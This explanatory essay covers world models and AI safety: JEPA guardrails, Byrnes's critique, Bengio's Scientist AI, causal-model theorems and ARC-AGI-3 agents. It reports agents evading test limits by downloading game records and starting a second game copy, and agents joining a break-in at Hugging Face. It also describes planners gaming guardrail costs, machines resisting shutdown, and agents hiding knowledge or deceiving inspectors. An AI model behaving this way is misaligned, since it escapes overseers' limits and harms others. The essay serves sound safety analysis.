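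In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, AMI's head of world models, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The robot results above come more from Meta and universities than from AMI, the company set up to pursue the idea. LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

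### How a guardrail can fail

In the hospital example, the guardrail depends on the robot's distance from a person, but V-JEPA 2 has no number for that distance in its state. The model represents each image as a 16 × 16 grid of patches with 1,408 numbers each, about 360,000 in all, and nobody has assigned them meanings. Engineers would have to train another network to estimate the distance from those numbers. The rule "stay a metre away" may be hard-coded, but the part that detects people is learned and can make mistakes. If it misses a patient behind a trolley, the straight route has a guardrail cost of zero and the robot takes it.

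Even when the state contains the relevant information, the cost may barely depend on it. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that a separate program could accurately read an object's position from the state, yet the position hardly affected the distance the planner was minimising. They improved planning by training the encoder so that distances between states matched real differences in the task. Engineers could do the same for features that matter to safety, but they would have to know in advance which features those were.

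JEPA also leaves out details that are hard to predict, and some of those may be dangerous, such as a child who might run into the corridor. To address this, LeCun proposes having the model predict several possible futures and choosing a plan that accounts for the worst one. That would help, but RoboJEPA predicts only one future for each plan.

People cannot easily check the predictions either. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists the lack of readable output as a drawback of the JEPA approach. Zholus and colleagues built a decoder that turns predicted states into video, but it also adds movement between the predicted frames, so a convincing video may show things the world model never predicted. People can at least read a language agent's plan, though it may be misleading. A planner does leave engineers a useful record of which actions it evaluated and how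 each one scored.

Searching for the lowest-cost plan makes prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose 800 possible routes are faster than the safe one but pass too close to a patient, and the model misjudges one in 500 such routes as safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous route looks safe is 1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰, or about 80%. Because the planner prefers faster routes, it would choose a dangerous one about 80% of the time, even though the model judges each dangerous route correctly 99.8% of the time.

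Designers can reduce this problem by penalising plans whose results are uncertain, or by limiting the search to familiar actions. Assran and colleagues restricted each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Replanning after every action also corrects some mistakes before they grow. But these measures suit a robot arm better than an agent expected to find new solutions, because new solutions are unlike the training data.

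Even when the world model predicts a state perfectly, the cost function can assign it the wrong cost. The hospital robot could satisfy its guardrail by locking the corridor doors, so that no patient came within a metre. Designers would then add a penalty for locking doors, and the planner would look for the way to keep people out that had the next lowest cost. This resembles reward hacking in language models, which also exploits a measurable target, but the planner exploits the target while acting instead of learning to exploit it in training.

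### Byrnes's critique of the built-in drives

LeCun's paper suggests that the intrinsic cost might include something like pain, hunger and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and discomfort at human suffering. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write such a cost so that it would make a highly capable machine either controllable or kind.

Hunger, pain and curiosity all give a machine reasons to resist control. If a machine is designed to avoid low battery charge and people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Byrnes argued that leaving these drives out would not be enough, because a machine may need curiosity to learn, and almost any ambitious goal gives it similar reasons. For example, a machine whose goal is to design a better solar cell has a reason to stop people from switching it off before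 it finishes.

LeCun gave no procedure for building the kinder drives, so Byrnes suggested one. People would watch video from the machine's cameras, rate how happy the humans in it looked, and note whether they were praising the machine or in pain. Engineers would train a network to reproduce these judgments, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Such a machine might give people endless heroin, because they would look happy and thank it. It might also discover that certain strange textures in a video produce extremely high ratings from the network, then make such videos and stop anyone from turning them off.

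In both cases, the machine is searching for situations unlike anything the people rated. Freezing the network stops the machine from tampering with its ratings, but it makes any mistakes in them permanent. The trainable part of the cost, which estimates future intrinsic costs, has the same weakness, because the search will find the kind of plan that this part wrongly rates as excellent.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, accepts that the design is not provably safe but points out that training language models on human feedback isn't either. It proposes changes to the architecture and continuing work to keep people's and machines' models in agreement. This is a fair defence of doing the research, and Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since most humans have some kind impulses. But LeCun claimed that his design would provide control, and on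 that point Byrnes is right, because the design specifies where the penalties go but not what they should measure.

The objection is much weaker for a machine with a narrow job. A warehouse robot arm needs no curiosity or social drives, and simple limits on force, speed and position would prevent most of the harm it could do. Objective-driven planning could make such machines safer well before anyone solves Byrnes's problem.

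### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to keep the causal world model and remove the goals. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not act. One part generates theories about what causes the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientist AI has no equivalent of the cost that LeCun's machine chooses actions to lower.

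Scientist AI could still act as a guardrail for another company's agent. Before the agent acted, it would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over its theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory is 90% likely and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm from an action, while another is 10% likely and predicts a 20% chance. The average, weighted by likelihood, is about 2.1%, so a rule against actions with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop the agent. A planner that relied only on the likelier theory would go ahead. Averaging partly protects against the overconfident predictions that a search tends to exploit, but only if the system's theories include one under which the action is dangerous, and someone would still have to define harm.

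Scientist AI does not act, so it learns causes less easily than LeCun's machine, which can try something and see what happens. Scientist AI has to rely on experiments that people have already run or that it suggests to them. When the existing data fit several causal theories equally well, it should report its uncertainty, which is safe but not always useful.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding, roughly 3% of what AMI Labs raised nine months later. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on smaller models and then try to persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. The 2025 proposal outlined a research programme and did not include a test of a complete system.

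Even a successful Scientist AI might not stay free of goals for long. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim, take that action, report the result and ask again. A few lines of ordinary code could automate this loop, and the combined system would then be an agent whose goal came from the scaffold.

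## Whether language-model agents already build causal world models

LeCun proposes giving a machine a separate world model to plan with. A language-model agent has no such component, but it may still learn a world model while learning to act. If it does, the claim about world models also applies to today's agents, and people can check whether their world models have made them easier to control.

### How an agent's choices reveal what it knows

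In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They describe the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility U. Someone intervenes, for example by fixing a variable at one value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

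Suppose that, for every such intervention and every random mixture of them,

E[U, agent's policy] ≥ E[U, best policy] − δ

The agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model P′, in which

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

for the variables v that affect the utility. The error γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. A diagnostic program guesses whether a patient is ill, without any information about that patient, and scores a point for each correct guess. It should guess "ill" once the chance of illness passes 50%. An experimenter makes a fraction q of the patients ill and leaves the rest alone. If the natural rate of illness is p, the chance of illness becomes q + (1 − q)p. If the program changes its guess at q = 37.5%, p must be 20%. Repeating the test after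 giving every patient a drug shows what information the program has about the drug's effect on the illness.

The theorem requires that the best decision depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. It also assumes that the decision does not change the environment in ways that affect the utility. This assumption holds for diagnosis but not for most agents' work. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents that act on their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends it. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable, which is the hardest condition to meet. An agent that copes with fewer interventions may have learned only part of the causal model.

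### An error bound for agents with long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers changes of goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

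Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps must therefore have learned this probability to within 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing accuracy to within 1 point at the same success rate would require goals of about 10,000 steps.

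Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs to know which action is most likely to work. Given two actions, it should choose the first whether their chances of success are 2% and 1% or 99% and 50%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities.

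The bound is weakest for rare transitions, which matter most for safety. With the same n and δ, a transition with a true probability of 0.1% has an error bound of 0.63 percentage points, over six times the probability itself. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, which the agent may not use to plan. It also doesn't cover environments that the agent sees only in part, such as a company's computer network.

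The 2025 result also requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 one does. An agent can reach many goals by knowing what its own actions lead to, without knowing which of two simultaneous events caused the other. But it also needs to know that to adapt when someone else changes the environment.

### Four ways to model an unfamiliar game

Neither theorem shows that any particular language-model agent meets its conditions. ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games test for world models more directly, because an agent has to discover the rules by playing. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (May 2026) described an agent that had to write its model of each game as a Python program. It could run the program to predict the result of a move before making it. With GPT-5.5 it scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and finished 15 of them, and with GPT-5.4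 it scored 41.29% and finished eight. Rodionov suspected that in the failed games the agent often settled on a wrong model too early and kept refining it.

That agent combined several ideas, which he separated in July in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026). He compared four variants, all running in Codex with files, a command line and Python:

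- The textual variant had to keep a written description of the game.
- The executable variant also had to maintain a simulator and a planner as code.
- The simplification variant added regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification variant added a fixed structure for the code, and programs that replayed every recorded move and compared the predicted grid with the real one, cell by cell.

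Each variant played each game once with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the average score in percent, with price-weighted token use, in millions, in brackets.

| Variant | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 34.2 (81) | 40.7 (98) | 58.9 (63) | 72.5 (68) |
| Executable | 33.5 (66) | 44.7 (104) | 51.2 (54) | 69.7 (74) |
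| Simplification | 30.6 (127) | 53.1 (177) | 58.4 (138) | 73.1 (163) |
| Verification | 39.2 (148) | 53.7 (204) | 65.6 (205) | 74.8 (222) |

Across the variants, the newer model added an average of about 24 points and the higher effort about 14. The best and worst variants in each column were 5 to 14 points apart. Requiring a simulator without any checks raised the score in only one of the four settings. Rodionov suggests that, with GPT-5.5, maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game.

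The verification variant came first in all four columns. If the four variants were equally good, one of them would do this by chance in about one in 64 experiments, so the checks, or something that came with them, probably helped. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification agent scored 4.8% on a game where the textual agent scored 90.6%. That game alone lowered the verification agent's average by 3.4 points, more than its final lead of 2.3 points. The agent's fixed code structure may also have helped, but Rodionov did not test that separately.

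Checking raised scores, but the verification variant used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual one. With GPT-5.5, the textual variant at extra high effort scored 7 points more than the verification variant at high effort and used a third of the tokens.

Rodionov then ran updated versions of these two variants with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra high effort, the verification variant finished all 183 levels and scored 99.0%, while the textual variant missed five and scored 92.3%. At maximum effort, both finished every level. The verification variant scored 98.8% with 7,758 moves and the textual variant 96.0% with 10,111, compared with a human baseline of 17,135 moves. The verification variant used 3.4 times as many tokens as the textual variant.

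Sol had scored 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's two memory settings and no command line. The tests differed in other ways, but being able to save files and run code probably made a large difference, even when the agent did not have to build a simulator. The textual agent could write short programs, so its success does not show that it succeeded without using code.

The games are also public, and Sol came out after them. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games and blocked general internet access, but a model could still recognise a game from its training data.

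### The notes and programs GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself

GPT-6 Astra also did well on hidden games, although the published examples of its notes and programs come from public games. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which kept only the notes Astra chose to write, it developed a compact notation. In one game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, its plan at one point read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This means lengthening the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pulling the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, then shortening the colour-8 mechanism to 1. Other notes listed the screen position of the control for each operation, or the player's position, direction and turn number.

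In the PRO-LONG scaffold, where Astra could run code, it wrote a set of programs for each game. For one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program that found routes, then wrote others to handle combat and predict the patrols. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what happened. Rodionov's verification programs did much the same job, but Astra wrote this one itself.

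ARC Prize concluded that ARC-AGI-3 required AI to "efficiently synthesize causal world models" and that "Astra clears this bar". The description is fair by the definition used here, because a player intervenes with every move and later levels combine earlier rules in new ways, so remembering which moves worked before is not enough. But the evidence comes from Astra's play and notes, not from a systematic test of its predictions.

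ARC Prize also said that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it did not call Astra a general intelligence. The games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. An agent that misjudges a rule sees the error at once and can usually try again.

### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

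To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and speeds, the search found the correct law on all five samples.

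The team found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello. The boards a network reconstructed often had pieces wrong but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves, so the network had learned little beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor. Newton's law appears many times in language models' training data, so the difficulty here was recognising that it applied.

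Two later studies dispute what the orbit experiment shows. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its internal activity. This recovered the inverse-square pattern, with correlations above 0.9 on unfamiliar systems, while methods that retrained the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

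Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead blame the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate the force.

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the coordinates themselves. A network given the last 100 positions mostly learned the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler had. One given only the last two learned the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. The ellipse network made the better long-range predictions, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it.

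The two networks should make different predictions after an intervention, and this is the difference between a world model and a causal world model. If an asteroid knocked a planet off course, a network that continues the old ellipse would be wrong until it had seen enough of the new orbit. One that calculates the force from the latest positions would adjust almost immediately.

These results are consistent with the two theorems, which apply only to agents that have to choose an action, reach a new goal or adapt to a change. The orbit networks learned only from observation and didn't have to do any of these things. For language models, this suggests that reinforcement learning on varied tasks is more likely to produce causal knowledge than training on text prediction alone, though no experiment described here has tested that directly.

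### Unfamiliar physics, with and without a task

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find physical laws they have never read about. It gave eleven models 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. A model could place particles, watch them move and revise its theory, then had to submit a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion. The best models passed about half the worlds. They consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

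In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by not telling the models there was anything to find. Each model could push, throw and build things in a simulated room. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different. GPT-6 Astra discovered the changed law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other eleven models never did.

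In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, and any push or throw paused the force for ten time steps. Astra noticed the ball start moving again, postponed its planned collision test and measured the delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

When Astra was told to find a law and given a clue about the room, its success rate rose from 16.7% (7 of 42 runs) to 28.6% (12 of 42), an increase that could easily be due to chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40.

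These scores are far below Astra's near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3, partly because the grading was strict. A report had to give the law's conditions and constants, and nearly all of Astra's reports made only claims that its experiments supported. The games also give an agent a reason to keep investigating, because it cannot finish a level while its model of the rules is badly wrong. Current agents seem to build causal models when a task requires them, and much less often otherwise. An agent's model may therefore leave out many side effects that don't interfere with its task.

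### World models in code and in weights

A world model written as code is much easier to check than the one in LeCun's planner. In LeCun's design, engineers would have to train another network to estimate how far the hospital robot is from a patient. In a program like Astra's for the maze game, a guard's position can be a named variable. A person can read and correct the code that predicts the guard's movements, and add a line that rejects any plan that passes too close to the guard.

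The code restrains the agent only if the agent has to use it. Rodionov's May agent had instructions to send its moves through a program that stopped at the first wrong prediction, but it could bypass the program and play directly. In the July experiment, the agent was also responsible for running its own checks. A stricter scaffold could simulate each move and apply the safety rule before accepting it.

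Even then, the code might not contain everything that guides the agent. Sol finished every level without having to maintain a simulator, so much of what it worked out may have existed only in its reasoning. An agent could keep a program that looks honest to inspectors but choose its moves on other grounds. Passing the replay test also proves only that a program fits what has already happened. In a game, the first wrong prediction wastes a few moves, but an agent that wrongly expects a command to be harmless may delete a company's records.

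Richens and colleagues suggest using their 2025 theorem to extract the world model held in a capable agent's weights, which could then be used to check plans. Their method needs only the agent's choices, not access to its weights. But their test environment had only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate, whereas a single ARC-AGI-3 grid has 4,096 cells and would have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states even with two colours. They leave to future research the development of methods that work at a realistic scale. The guarantee also depends on the agent pursuing the goals it receives, so an agent that deliberately failed some of them could hide what it had learned.

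Looking inside the network is no easier yet. In the orbit studies, researchers disagreed about whether the network contained a particular law, even though they knew exactly which law to look for and the network was far smaller than any frontier model.

### Predicting harm and avoiding it

Even a perfect world model that anyone could read would not reveal the agent's goals. Richens and Everitt proved a converse to their main theorem, that anyone who has the full causal model can calculate the best policy for any utility that depends on the environment. For example, a doctor and a poisoner could use the same knowledge of drugs for opposite ends.

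Suppose an agent correctly predicts that breaking into another company's server would complete its task 90% of the time and always cause harm, while the honest method would work 60% of the time and harm nobody. Let S be 1 if the task succeeds and H be 1 if someone is harmed.

| What the agent maximises | Break-in | Honest method |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| S − H | −0.1 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises S breaks in, while one that makes the same predictions but maximises S − H does not. More accurate predictions would not stop the first agent from breaking in, and might help it find a break-in that works 95% of the time.

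Rodionov saw a mild version of this while developing his agents. In early versions of his test, an agent could find a game's real name, for example by listing the programs running on the computer. One GPT-5.5 agent appears to have used such a name to download a public record of the game. A GPT-5.4 agent apparently started a second copy of its game, where it could have tried moves that didn't count. Because a second copy predicts the game perfectly, this agent got an ideal world model, but by evading the test's limits. Rodionov stopped this with ordinary scaffolding: he removed the names, cut off general internet access and made the server refuse a second copy.

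OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also understood that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task, but hundreds of them joined in.

Good prediction helps an agent that already has the goal of avoiding harm, because it can predict an accident and choose another action. It also helps an overseer simulate a plan before approving it. LeCun's guardrail cost is meant to supply the goal of avoiding harm as well. A language-model agent has no such term in its decisions, so its restraint has to come from training or from limits the scaffold enforces.
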